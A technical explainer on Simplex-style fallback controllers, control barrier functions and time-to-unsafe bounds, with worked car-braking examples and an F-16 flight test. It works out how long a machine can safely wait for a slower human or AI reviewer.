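# Safe fallback controllers and how long they can wait for a slower reviewer

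## What must hold while a system waits for review

A fallback controller is a program that takes over a machine when the program normally in charge can no longer be trusted. Cars, drones and aircraft carry such controllers, and software agents have a partial counterpart. Fallback controllers usually guard against faults, but they can also keep a machine safe while it waits for a slower reviewer. A deployed system sometimes faces a decision that a larger AI model or a person would make better, but the answer may take seconds or minutes, and a moving machine keeps moving in the meantime. Control engineers can describe fairly exactly when the machine can safely wait.

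### Four parts and one request

The nominal controller does the task in normal operation. It may be a neural network or a very large body of code, and nobody has proved it safe. The fallback controller is simpler and only has to keep the system safe. A fast monitor sits between them and checks the system's state and the nominal controller's commands. The reviewer, a larger AI model or a person, is slower and more capable than all three.

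A request begins with an observation, such as a camera frame. The monitor detects a problem in it, raises an alarm and sends the case to the reviewer. Until the verdict arrives, either the nominal controller stays in charge or the monitor hands over to the fallback controller. The verdict may be to continue, stop or do something else. Review latency is the total time from the observation until the verdict takes effect, including the time needed to detect the problem and carry out the verdict.

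After the fallback controller takes over, the monitor must also determine when to return control to the nominal controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets a dwell time, during which the system settles under the fallback controller before the nominal one resumes control.

In *AEGIS* (2026), the reviewer is a model. A probe reads the internal activations of a lightweight robot policy at every step. When the probe flags a step, a separate, stronger policy that needs too much compute to run constantly takes control. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) lists the requests a system can make when the reviewer is a person: approval before execution, confirmation midway, a takeover or a forced stop. Human attention is scarce, and *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that it is most useful where automation lacks a safe action or trustworthy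 evidence, for example just before an irreversible contact or in a state the policy wasn't trained on.

### From Simplex to runtime assurance

The design goes back to factories, where engineers wanted to install new control software without halting the process, even though the new version might be faulty. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described a real-time software technology for doing this and demonstrated it on a plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition system, which is standard equipment in semiconductor manufacturing.

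Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) makes the general argument for a simple core. Foo's lecture notes on the paper illustrate it with sorting. If engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not quicksort, which is fast, they can run quicksort and pass its output through bubble sort. The second pass has almost nothing to do if quicksort worked and corrects the list if it didn't, so the list comes out sorted either way. The Boeing 777's flight software similarly pairs a sophisticated new primary controller with a secondary one based on the older 747. Sha also argues for a simple core because development effort is limited. Under his model of reliability, a team that splits its effort over three independent versions of a program and takes a majority vote nearly always does worse than a team that puts all its effort into one version. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral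 dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Runtime assurance is the wider family that grew out of such designs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for any mechanism that checks an unverified controller's commands while the system runs and alters them when safety requires it. Simplex does this by switching controllers. Other methods change the command as little as possible, usually using a barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of a region known to be safe. In both cases the proof of safety does not depend on how the unverified controller works, so a more complex or newly updated one needs no new proof. The unverified controller can even be a human pilot.

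*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the fallback controller and the switching logic execute correctly. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can also change the system's dynamics, and a fallback controller designed for the intact machine may then fail.

### Safe now, and safe later

The state of a system, x, is the list of quantities that determine what it can do next. For a car approaching an obstacle on a straight road, these are the gap to the obstacle and the car's speed.

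- The **safe set** S contains the states that violate no safety constraint. Engineers write each constraint as a function φ that must satisfy φ(x) ≥ 0.
- An **invariant set** I is a set that the system never leaves under a given controller: if x(0) is in I, then x(t) is in I for every later t. Only invariant sets inside S matter here.
- The **recoverable set** R contains the states from which the fallback controller can bring the system into I without leaving S on the way.
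- The **time to unsafe** U(x) is the time until the system leaves S if it goes on under its present control.
- The **switching deadline** D(x) is the last moment up to which the system, still under its present control, remains in R.

Every recoverable state is safe, so D can never be later than U. Terminology varies. Hobbs and colleagues call S the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for an invariant subset of it, while *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states in S admissible.

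The switching deadline comes before the time to unsafe because of momentum. Take a car at 15 m/s with a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead and brakes that can slow it by 6 m/s². At constant speed it hits the obstacle after 50/15 = 3.33 s, which is the time to unsafe. But the car needs v²/2b = 225/12 = 18.75 m to stop, where v is the speed and b the braking. It must therefore start braking within the first 31.25 m, which it covers in 2.08 s. This is the switching deadline, and a review has to finish before it. If a driver or model answers after 3 s, the car is still a third of a second from impact, but the answer is almost a second too late to prevent the collision.

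In symbols, with d for the gap:

U = d/v and D = d/v − v/2b

The difference, v/2b, is 1.25 s here and grows with speed. At 30 m/s the car would need 75 m to stop, so with 50 m left it is already outside the recoverable set and too late to avoid a collision by braking, although it will not hit anything for another 1.67 s. According to Foo's notes, the monitor therefore cannot use the edge of S as its switching rule, because a car that starts braking just before the wall will still hit it.

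There is seldom such a formula for a robot arm that handles objects under a learned policy, so researchers look for the deadline by experiment. *RESCUE* (2026) defines a recoverability horizon as the last checkpoint in a run at which an intervention still meets a criterion for recovery. In its example, with a threshold of 0.5, the run is still recoverable at step 48 but not at step 56. This horizon depends on the available interventions and the time left for the task, so a better rescue policy would change it. *RESCUE* also does not assume that recoverability only declines during a run. A manipulation task might offer a second chance to recover, unlike a car approaching a wall at constant speed, which does not regain a lost chance to stop.

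### Why recovery has no time limit

The definition of R requires the system to stay safe forever after the switch, even when the wait is only a few seconds. Yang, Islam and colleagues explain in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that, in general, nobody has a bound on how long the fallback controller needs to overcome the system's momentum towards unsafe states. They use "momentum" broadly, so a tank that keeps filling after its pump receives the order to stop would count. A check with a fixed horizon can miss a failure just beyond it. For example, a check that covers the next five seconds will pass a car that hits a wall in the sixth.

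We cannot simulate an unbounded future, but Hobbs and colleagues show that it is enough to compute the fallback trajectory for a finite time T and check that it stays in S throughout and ends in a known invariant set. By definition, the system then stays in that set, so the rest of the trajectory needs no simulation. For the car, T is the 2.5 s of full braking and the invariant set is standstill short of the obstacle.

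An unbounded safety guarantee can still be weak in practice, since it may not limit how long the system takes to return to its usual range. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticizes existing designs for setting no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course, and proposes fallback controllers that guarantee timely recovery as well as safety.

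### The condition for a safe wait

Let L be the review latency, counted from the observation x. If the system carries on as before, the wait is safe when

L = detection + review + switching ≤ D(x)

If the car's monitor needs 0.2 s to detect the problem and the brakes need 0.3 s to respond, the reviewer has 1.58 s to answer. If no answer has come by then, the monitor must apply the brakes automatically, so that a late answer leads to an unnecessary stop rather than a collision. This calculation covers only braking. Before the reviewer can choose to steer round the obstacle instead, someone must separately check that there is still room to do so.

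The monitor samples the system at fixed intervals, which shortens the deadline a little further. Under the rule of Yang and colleagues, it computes at each sample every state that the system could reach before the next sample. The nominal controller keeps control only if none of those states is unsafe and all the states possible at the next sample are recoverable. By induction, if the system starts in a recoverable state, then at every later sample it is still in one or the fallback controller has already taken over. Ignoring brake delay, a monitor that samples the car every 0.1 s would have to switch at 2.0 s, when 20 m remain, because at 2.1 s only 18.5 m would be left. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common shortcut, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one interval.

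Latency varies from one request to the next, and an average doesn't show how often responses arrive too late. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that, under the real workload, the probability of the total delay exceeding the physical deadline stay below a tolerated rate. The paper also distinguishes the speed of an answer from the age of the observation behind it. A verdict that reaches the car after 1.5 s is based on an image in which the obstacle was 22.5 m further away.

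A reviewer's delay has to be counted until the verdict takes effect, as a near-crash over Arizona in May 2016 shows. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. The instructor's judgement was correct and came while recovery was still possible, but only the unconscious student could act on it. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a fallback controller fitted to these jets since 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

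The designers of that system used a measure similar to the switching deadline, which they called time available. It reaches zero when a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from many angles and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used these choices to set a criterion of 1.5 s: an automatic recovery that began with less time available than that did not count as a nuisance. Switching early also carries a risk. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

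### Three ways to wait

If the deadline is too short for the reviewer, the system can change what it does in the meantime. The car from the example has these options:

| While it waits, the car | Time to unsafe | Switching deadline |
|---|---|---|
| keeps its speed of 15 m/s | 3.33 s | 2.08 s |
| brakes gently, at 2 m/s² | 5.00 s | 4.44 s |
| brakes at 3 m/s² | none | none: it stops after 5 s, 12.5 m short |

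Continuing as before loses nothing if the alarm is false, and it is suitable when even the reviewer's slowest answers arrive before the deadline. Slowing a car with a third of its available braking more than doubles the time for review, and the car has lost only some speed if the reviewer decides it should go on. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes a graded version for autonomous systems in general, in which breaching a hard threshold narrows the range of permitted actions, persistent breaches trigger a conservative policy, and sustained high risk requires a person's authorisation before the system commits to an action.

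A holding state removes the time limit on review because it lies in an invariant set. Detection and switching must still finish before the deadline, but the review may then take a minute or a day. Hobbs and colleagues give the standard cases: ground vehicles and aircraft that can hover come to rest, fixed-wing aircraft fly a loiter circle, and spacecraft enter a safe orbit. Many of these sets are infinitely thin, so the smallest disturbance pushes the system out. The designer must either show that the controller brings it back or find a larger invariant region around the set.

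Stopping is not always a safe way to wait. A robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone can cause harm if it stops immediately. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that no response is safe for every system, and that each task may need its own transition to a state of least risk. The driving software in *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each recovery manoeuvre before executing it. If none passes, it brakes conservatively, which does not carry the same assurance. Slowing the car probably helps, but nobody has shown that it can wait there safely.

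## Barrier functions and waits without a time limit

A car that has stopped short of an obstacle can wait for a reviewer indefinitely, because standstill is an invariant set, but it makes no progress while it waits. Some invariant sets are much larger than a single resting state, and inside them the system can keep working under the nominal controller and needs correction only near the edge. A barrier function, written h, describes such a set by giving each state a number that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. A fast program can then check any command by calculating how quickly it would make h fall.

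### From the edge to the interior

The theorem behind this is older than digital control. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace it to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the condition under which a system never leaves a set. Write ḣ for the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The set of states with h ≥ 0 is invariant if and only if

ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

The system can leave the safe set only by crossing its edge, so it is enough that h does not fall there. The theorem also needs h to have a non-zero slope at the edge. Without this requirement, one could choose h = d³ for a car, where d is the gap to an obstacle and v is the car's speed. Then ḣ = −3d²v, which is zero at d = 0 whatever the speed, so the condition would hold even for a car that drives into the obstacle.

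Nagumo's condition applies only on the edge of the safe set. A controller built on it alone would pass every nominal command until the system reached the edge, then correct abruptly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, note that such controllers can chatter, flipping rapidly between two commands. Earlier work on barrier functions required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which is safe but far too strict, because if h measures how much room a car has left, the car could never use up any of it.

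The control barrier function, in the form that Ames and his co-authors developed, lies between the two. It requires

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. The condition on the edge is therefore Nagumo's, and the set is invariant. A function h qualifies as a control barrier function if, in every state, the machine has at least one command within its physical limits that satisfies the inequality.

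The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. In this case the proof takes two lines. The quantity e^(γt)h changes at the rate e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which the condition keeps at zero or above. So e^(γt)h never drops below its starting value, and

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt)

With γ = 0.5 per second, each halving of h takes at least 1.4 s. Exponential decay never reaches zero, so a system that starts inside the set never reaches the edge.

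Designers give up little by using this condition. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues includes a converse result. If some controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, and h has a non-zero slope on the set's edge, then h satisfies the inequality inside the set for some α.

### A filter that changes as little as possible

The inequality usually leaves a range of permitted commands. A safety filter is a small program that chooses from this range the command closest to the one the nominal controller wanted:

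minimise |u − u_nominal|², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and u within the machine's limits

For many machines, the command u enters the equations of motion linearly, so the constraint is also linear in u. The problem is then a quadratic program, a standard type that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues mention related controllers running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars. At that rate, a filter can make hundreds of corrections while a slow reviewer works on one answer.

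The car from the previous section, which can brake at up to b = 6 m/s², shows how this works. Let

h = d − v²/2b

This is the gap that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. Let u be its acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The gap shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so

ḣ = −v − vu/b = −v(1 + u/b)

Under full braking u = −b and ḣ = 0: the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the gap does. This is why h is a valid barrier function here. Full braking is always available, and it always satisfies the inequality. Setting ḣ ≥ −γh and solving for u gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits:

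u ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

The filter needs no optimisation software because it has only one command to choose. It passes on the lower of the nominal acceleration and this bound. At 15 m/s the bound is as follows.

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration with γ = 0.5 | Highest acceleration with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 31.25 m | 0.25 m/s² | 19 m/s² |
| 28.75 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 23.75 m | 5 m | −5 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
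| 18.75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

With γ = 0.5, the car may hold its speed at 50 m, must use two thirds of its full braking at 28.75 m, and must brake fully at 18.75 m. With γ = 2, it can hold its speed for longer but must then brake more sharply. A very large γ would make the filter behave almost like a Simplex switch, which does nothing until full braking is the only option left.

The bound can also be written in terms of the switching deadline. For a car at constant speed, the deadline was D = d/v − v/2b, which equals h/v, so the filter's rule is u ≤ b(γD − 1). The filter therefore starts to slow a car that is holding its speed once the deadline falls below 1/γ, which is 2 s in this example.

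Suppose the nominal controller keeps trying to hold 15 m/s. The filter starts to act 48.75 m from the obstacle and never brakes harder than about 3.5 m/s². Five seconds later, the car is less than 3 m from the obstacle and moving at under 2 m/s. The switching deadline shrinks to a little over 0.8 s, then grows again because the car's speed is falling faster than h. Since the deadline never reaches zero, there is no maximum permissible review latency. The guarantee lasts as long as the filter runs and its model of the car remains valid.

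In general, the condition also brings back a system that noise or a small modelling error has pushed just outside the set. There h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise. This doesn't work for the car, because at h = −1 m and 15 m/s the bound is about −6.2 m/s², which is harder braking than the car can manage. The car's h is valid only inside its set, so the filter has to be running before the car gets too close.

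### Why "distance is positive" is not enough

The brakes cannot immediately affect the barrier condition if h is the distance itself, h = d, although that choice would be more natural because the crash happens at d = 0. The distance changes at the rate −v, which does not include the acceleration u, and braking takes time to change the speed. With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes v ≤ γd. At 15 m/s, with 20 m to go and γ = 0.5, the condition is 15 ≤ 10, which is false no matter what the car does with its brakes.

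The set where d is positive also contains states from which the car can no longer stop in time, such as 30 m/s with 50 m left. Hobbs and colleagues call these inevitable collision states. A set that contains them cannot be invariant, so a valid h must exclude them. Subtracting the stopping distance does this for the car.

An easier repair would work if brakes could be arbitrarily strong. The 2019 survey describes exponential control barrier functions, which apply the condition to a higher derivative of h in which the command does appear. For the car, this gives a rule of the form u ≤ k₁d − k₂v. The car with 20 m left at 15 m/s could stop just in time by braking steadily at 5.6 m/s², and the constants k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 3 meet the theory's requirements for this starting point. A car that follows the rule as closely as it can first brakes at 5 m/s². Half a second later the rule requires 7.8 m/s²,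 but the brakes can deliver only 6, so the guarantee fails for a car that could have stopped in time.

In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues ran into the same limit with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed unless a slower car is ahead. Their safety rule was a common guideline that the gap in metres should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. In simulation, their car started at 18 m/s with a target speed of 22 m/s, about 150 m behind a car doing 10 m/s. It kept the required gap, but only by accelerating and braking beyond typical comfort limits. Once they capped the force at the wheels, the original barrier function was no longer guaranteed to work, so they had to derive new ones. One is simple and cautious, and the other gives the largest possible safe set if rolling resistance is ignored. For lane keeping, they used the remaining room to the side minus the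 square of the sideways speed divided by twice the maximum sideways acceleration, which is the braking formula applied to sideways motion.

These formulas exist because the models are small. For more complicated machines, finding a valid h is the hard part of the method, and in 2016 the same authors called the general problem with limited commands and higher derivatives an open question. The largest invariant set can in principle be found by solving a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. A grid with 100 values for each quantity has 10,000 points for the car's gap and speed, and 10¹⁶ points for a simplified model of a fighter jet with eight quantities.

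Engineers can instead search for h among polynomials of a fixed degree, which takes less computation but may find a set much smaller than necessary. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, warn that methods of both kinds may not scale to systems with many state variables. They favour a third approach, which simulates a backup policy forward from the current state and derives h from the result. The formula for the car can be derived this way by hand, because h is the smallest gap that would occur under full braking.

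A filter with a poor h can work for a long time before it reaches a state in which no available command satisfies the inequality. The quadratic program then has no solution, so the designer must decide in advance what the machine will do in that case. Rabiee and Hoagg's controller continuously measures how close the program is to having no solution and gradually shifts control to the backup policy as the margin shrinks.

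### A fighter jet held at its limits

The best test of a long wait at the edge of the safe set was done in flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports on five flights in September 2024 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. A filter supervised a human pilot in the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test autonomy software. In many of the 14 test points, the pilot was told to try to break the limits, so the pilot is a fair stand-in for a nominal controller that has gone wrong while the reviewer has not yet responded.

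The filter does not solve a quadratic program, because that would require derivatives of h that are expensive to compute for an aircraft. It blends two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup

The backup command steers a level 180-degree turn away from danger. Its weight λ is close to 0 deep inside the safe region and rises to 1 at the region's edge, where the backup command completely replaces the pilot's.

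In one test the aircraft had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against the ceiling for a while, then against the floor, and crossed neither. The weight stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control, and the weight dropped quickly once the pilot turned away from the limit. In another test the filter turned the aircraft parallel to a virtual fence. The pilot then spent about 25 s giving aggressive commands to roll towards the fence, but the filter kept the aircraft alongside it. In the longest test described, the pilot tried repeatedly over ten minutes to break a combination of fence, floor and g-force limits.

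The only reported violations were of the 4 g limit, which the measured value exceeded by fractions of a g. The filter enforced this limit by capping the command, on the assumption that the aircraft responds with a simple lag. The real response is more complicated and overshoots, so this error in the model led to small violations. The aircraft also bobbed up and down while the pilot was pushing against the floor. A stronger blend would reduce the bobbing but take more control away from the pilot, which the team did not want.

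The tests show that a filter can hold a fast aircraft at its limits for minutes against a pilot who is trying to cross them. But 14 test points on one aircraft are far too few to estimate how often such a filter would fail in service. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of software for autonomous robots, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the tests.

### Safety without progress

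Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually does. Ames and colleagues credit Leslie Lamport with introducing this notion of safety for computer programs in 1977. A barrier function gives only safety. A car that never moves satisfies every barrier function in this section. The filtered car that creeps towards its obstacle is also safe, but it will never get past, because its nominal controller only commands it to drive straight on. A pilot who keeps pushing towards the fence will fly along it until they stop pushing.

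A designer can add the task to the quadratic program as a second constraint. In the cruise controller of 2016, the safety constraint is hard, while the constraint on reaching the desired speed is soft, so the program can violate it with a penalty. If both were hard, the program might have no solution when they conflicted. The car speeds up when the road is clear and otherwise settles at the speed of the car in front. The controller still sacrifices the task whenever safety requires it, so a system stuck at the edge of its safe set remains there until the reviewer supplies a better plan.

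Waiting may also use up a resource such as fuel. An aircraft burns fuel as it flies along a fence, and a filter that constrains only altitude, position and g-force does not account for this. Hobbs and colleagues avoid the problem in an example with two spacecraft, whose constraints include not running out of fuel. One spacecraft can wait at a fixed distance ahead of or behind the other in the same orbit, or drift around it in an ellipse. Both work with the engine off, so fuel does not limit the wait.

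The filter protects only against dangers that the designer has put into h. Singletary and colleagues left nearby aircraft to be added later, so the filter they tested could have steered the jet into another plane while keeping it within its altitude limits. In some of their tests, the jet also lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered.

This matters especially for a system that is waiting for review, since it may have called the reviewer because it could not identify an object. If a car's camera picks up an object that the software cannot classify, and h does not account for it, the filter will let the car drive into the object while the reviewer is examining the image. Defining h so that every unidentified object counts as an obstacle until the verdict arrives protects the car, but the car will sometimes slow down for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

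## Time-to-unsafe bounds in seconds

A barrier filter removes the time limit on a review only if it can correct every command during the wait. Many systems have no such filter. Their nominal controller continues its existing plan during the review, so the monitor needs a bound on how many seconds that plan will stay safe, which a yes-or-no check can't provide. Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, describes a cruise controller that needs 20 ms to compute and verify a new command, while the safety proof for the current command holds for only another 19 ms. A scheduler that checks only whether the proof is valid now would start the computation and finish 1 ms too late. With a slow reviewer, the overrun can last seconds.

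### The exact horizon

Let A be a set of acceptable states, and let x(t) be the state t seconds from now if the controller in charge stays unchanged. The exact safe horizon is the time at which the system first leaves A:

τ*(x) = inf { t ≥ 0 : x(t) is not in A }

τ* is the time to unsafe if A is the safe set, and the switching deadline if A is the recoverable set. For the car at 15 m/s with a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead, the time to unsafe was 3.33 s and the switching deadline was 2.08 s.

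A monitor can rarely compute τ* exactly, because it would have to predict the whole path from a perfect model. It therefore needs a lower bound on τ*, since an overestimate can cause a collision, while an underestimate causes an unnecessary stop.

### Why a check on the nominal controller switches too late

A common design simulates the nominal controller for the next T seconds and hands over to the fallback controller if the simulation leaves the safe set. This can fail however accurate the simulation is, because the safe set can include states from which neither controller can avoid a crash. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a three-state system. The fallback controller can keep the system in the starting state forever. The nominal controller moves it to a second state, which is still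 safe, but from there both controllers lead to the third state, a crash. A monitor that looks one step ahead sees that the second state is safe and lets the nominal controller continue. For any fixed horizon, a long enough chain of states like the second one would cause the same failure.

The car has the same failure when the monitor's horizon is too short. A monitor with a horizon of T seconds switches when the obstacle is vT metres away. The car needs v²/2b metres to stop, so T must be at least v/2b. With braking of 6 m/s², a one-second horizon is long enough at speeds up to 12 m/s. At 15 m/s, the switch happens 15 m from the obstacle, but the car needs 18.75 m to stop and hits it at 6.7 m/s. A two-second horizon is long enough up to 24 m/s, but at 30 m/s the car hits the obstacle at 13 m/s.

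The rule of Yang and colleagues prevents such late switches by requiring the next state to be recoverable, but it can also block a safe controller. In a second example, Miller and colleagues change one transition so that the nominal controller would return from the second state to the first by itself. The fallback controller would still crash from the second state, so only the first state is recoverable. A monitor that follows the rule never lets the nominal controller act, even though that controller would never have caused an accident. A weak fallback controller thus shortens the time for review even when the nominal controller is behaving well.

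To recover some of this lost use, Miller and colleagues train a switching policy by reinforcement learning, with a crash penalty too large for any safe reward to outweigh. In cruise-control simulations, the trained policy used the nominal controller 54 to 72% of the time without a collision, compared with 12 to 19% for a rule based on reachable states. However, their safety theorem covers a policy that is optimal for a finite model, and training on simulated runs does not establish that the policy is optimal. Some of the simpler rules they tested violated safety, but only in the cruise-control runs, where the paper reports using the recoverable set. The three-state example is therefore clearer evidence of late switching than the simulations.

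### From a rate of fall to a number of seconds

Malik's bound starts from a safety margin h, such as a distance in metres, and a threshold h_min at which the guarantee ends. Every state with h ≥ h_min must lie in A. Suppose an engineer has proved in advance that, under the controller in charge,

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is a positive function. This looks like the barrier condition, but here α need not be zero at the threshold, so h may reach the threshold after a finite time. At the level s, the margin falls by at most α(s) per second, so it needs at least ds/α(s) seconds to fall by a small amount ds. Adding up these times from the threshold to the current margin gives the bound:

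Φ(x) = ∫ ds/α(s), from s = h_min to s = h(x)

The proof applies the chain rule once. As the system moves, Φ changes at the rate ḣ/α(h), which the condition keeps at or above −1, so the time budget shrinks by at most one second per second. A budget of Φ seconds therefore lasts at least Φ seconds. The system stays in A until the budget runs out, so Φ never exceeds τ*.

The engineer works out the integral before deployment. During operation, the monitor only measures h and puts it into a formula. If several constraints each have their own bound under the same controller, the monitor uses the smallest bound.

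For the car at a constant 15 m/s, the barrier function h = d − v²/2b falls at 15 m/s, so α is the constant 15 and Φ = h/15. With h = 31.25 m, this again gives the switching deadline of 2.08 s. The bound is exact because the margin falls at exactly the assumed rate.

The barrier filter used α(h) = γh. The integral is then

Φ = (1/γ) ln(h/h_min)

With γ = 0.5 per second, the same 31.25 m margin takes at least 6.9 s to fall to 1 m and at least 16.1 s to fall to 1 cm. The time grows without limit as the threshold approaches zero, which gives the unlimited wait described in the previous section. Malik's theorem requires a finite integral, so the barrier function is its limiting case. A car that holds its speed breaks the condition ḣ ≥ −γh as it approaches the obstacle, so its budget stays at 2.08 s.

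### When to ask and when to stop waiting

The scheduler needs two more numbers. L is the longest time from a request until a verified answer takes effect, including computation, communication, verification and handover. Δt is the time between samples. Malik uses these rules:

- When the budget Φ falls to L + 2Δt or less, request a new decision.
- When an answer arrives, calculate its budget from the state at that moment, and accept the answer only if this budget exceeds Δt by a chosen margin.
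- If a sample shows a budget of Δt or less, hand over to the fallback controller.

One of the two sampling periods in the request rule covers the drop in the budget between samples before the request, and the other covers the wait from the answer's arrival to the next sample. With L = 2 s and Δt = 0.05 s, the monitor sends its request at the first sample where the budget is 2.1 s or less. The budget was above 2.1 s at the previous sample and can have fallen by only 0.05 s since, so more than 2.05 s remain. The answer takes at most 2 s, so when it arrives the old plan still has more than 0.05 s left, enough to last until the next sample.

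The fallback rule only needs to account for one sampling period, Δt. If the budget is above Δt at one sample, it cannot reach zero before the next, so the system is safe in between. If the budget is Δt or less at that next sample, it is still positive, and the fallback controller takes over in time. This argument does not depend on L, so it holds even if the reviewer takes longer than expected.

When an approval arrives, the scheduler tests the plan against the current state, which guards against approvals based on an old observation. If the plan fails the test, the old plan stays in use. The scheduler sends a request only at the moment the budget drops below the threshold, so it will normally not send another, and a rejected answer usually ends in a fallback. An operator can also set a maximum age for each decision, regardless of the physical budget. Software agents seldom have an equation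 for their margin, so a lifetime chosen by judgement may be the only limit on an approval.

The proof assumes that the rate bound holds for the real machine, sampling is regular, the active plan does not change during a request, and the verifier never accepts a plan whose budget is too short. It also assumes that the fallback controller has an invariant set containing every state in which the budget is between zero and Δt. Without this last condition, the scheduler could switch too late, as in the three-state example, and hand over from a safe state that is no longer recoverable.

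Malik also assumes the switch to the fallback controller is instantaneous. Real brakes take time to respond, and a designer can allow for this by subtracting from h the distance covered during the delay. At 20 m/s, a 0.3 s delay reduces h by 6 m.

The sampling period has an upper limit. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, considers a vehicle that starts from rest and can accelerate or brake at up to A. If it accelerates fully for τ seconds between two checks, it covers Aτ²/2 and then needs the same distance again to stop. With r metres of room, the time between checks can therefore be at most √(r/A), which is 2.9 s for 50 m and 6 m/s². Slagel and colleagues found that they needed such a limit while building a machine-checked proof of the design.

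### The cruise-control benchmark

Malik tested the scheduler on a simulated car that follows another. The follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², has a top speed of 20 m/s and must stay at least 3 m behind the leader. The benchmark compares five rules for deciding when to compute a new command, with computing latencies of 10, 50 and 100 ms and samples 5 to 50 ms apart.

| Rule for starting a new computation | Safety violations | Computations at 100 ms latency | Time per check |
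|---|---|---|---|
| at fixed intervals | none | 238 | 3 µs |
| when the gap falls to 3 m | one in every setting | 0 | 3 µs |
| when the gap falls to 5.55 m | one in every setting | 5 | 3 µs |
| when an online simulation predicts a gap of 5.55 m | none | 0 | 121 µs |
| when the time bound Φ falls to L + 2Δt | none | 3 | 2 µs |

Both rules based on the current gap acted too late. The time bound was as safe as the online simulation, which integrates the equations of motion in 1 ms steps at every sample, and each check took 60.5 times less computing time. This saving would probably be larger for a slow reviewer, because the simulation has to look further ahead when the latency is longer, while the formula for the bound takes the same time for any latency. However, the simulation's 121 µs is already negligible next to a review that takes seconds, so the saving matters mainly on very small processors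 or with far more complicated models.

The benchmark is weak evidence about how long a fallback controller can wait, because its longest latency is 100 ms. The scheduler requested new decisions in only two settings, three times in the one with 100 ms latency and eight times in the one with samples 50 ms apart. It requested none in the others, so it never had to wait there.

### An unsound rate in the example

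The benchmark's own bound is also wrong for the car it describes, although the theorem behind it is correct. Malik defines h as the gap minus 5.55 m and assumes a limit on the closing speed, the speed at which the follower approaches the leader:

α(h) = √(4² + 2·8·h)

This allows 4 m/s at h = 0 and 20 m/s at h = 24 m. The integral of its inverse is

Φ = (√(16 + 16h) − 4)/8

The figure of 8 m/s² is the follower's greatest acceleration plus the leader's greatest braking, which is the fastest the closing speed can rise. But a car at the limit must reduce its closing speed at 8 m/s² to stay within it. Squaring the limit gives v² = 16 + 16h, and since h falls at the rate v, differentiating gives a change in closing speed of −8 m/s². The follower can brake at only 6 m/s², and if the leader brakes too, the closing speed falls even more slowly or does not fall at all.

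At h = 24 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, which is just within the limit, the formula gives 2.0 s. If the closing speed stays constant, the margin is gone after 24/20 = 1.2 s. If the follower brakes fully from the start behind a leader at constant speed, the margin lasts 1.57 s, and the final closing speed is 10.6 m/s instead of the assumed 4 m/s.

The result is worse when the leader is stationary. The gap is then 29.55 m, but a car at 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the leader at nearly 7 m/s, yet the formula still gives a budget of two seconds.

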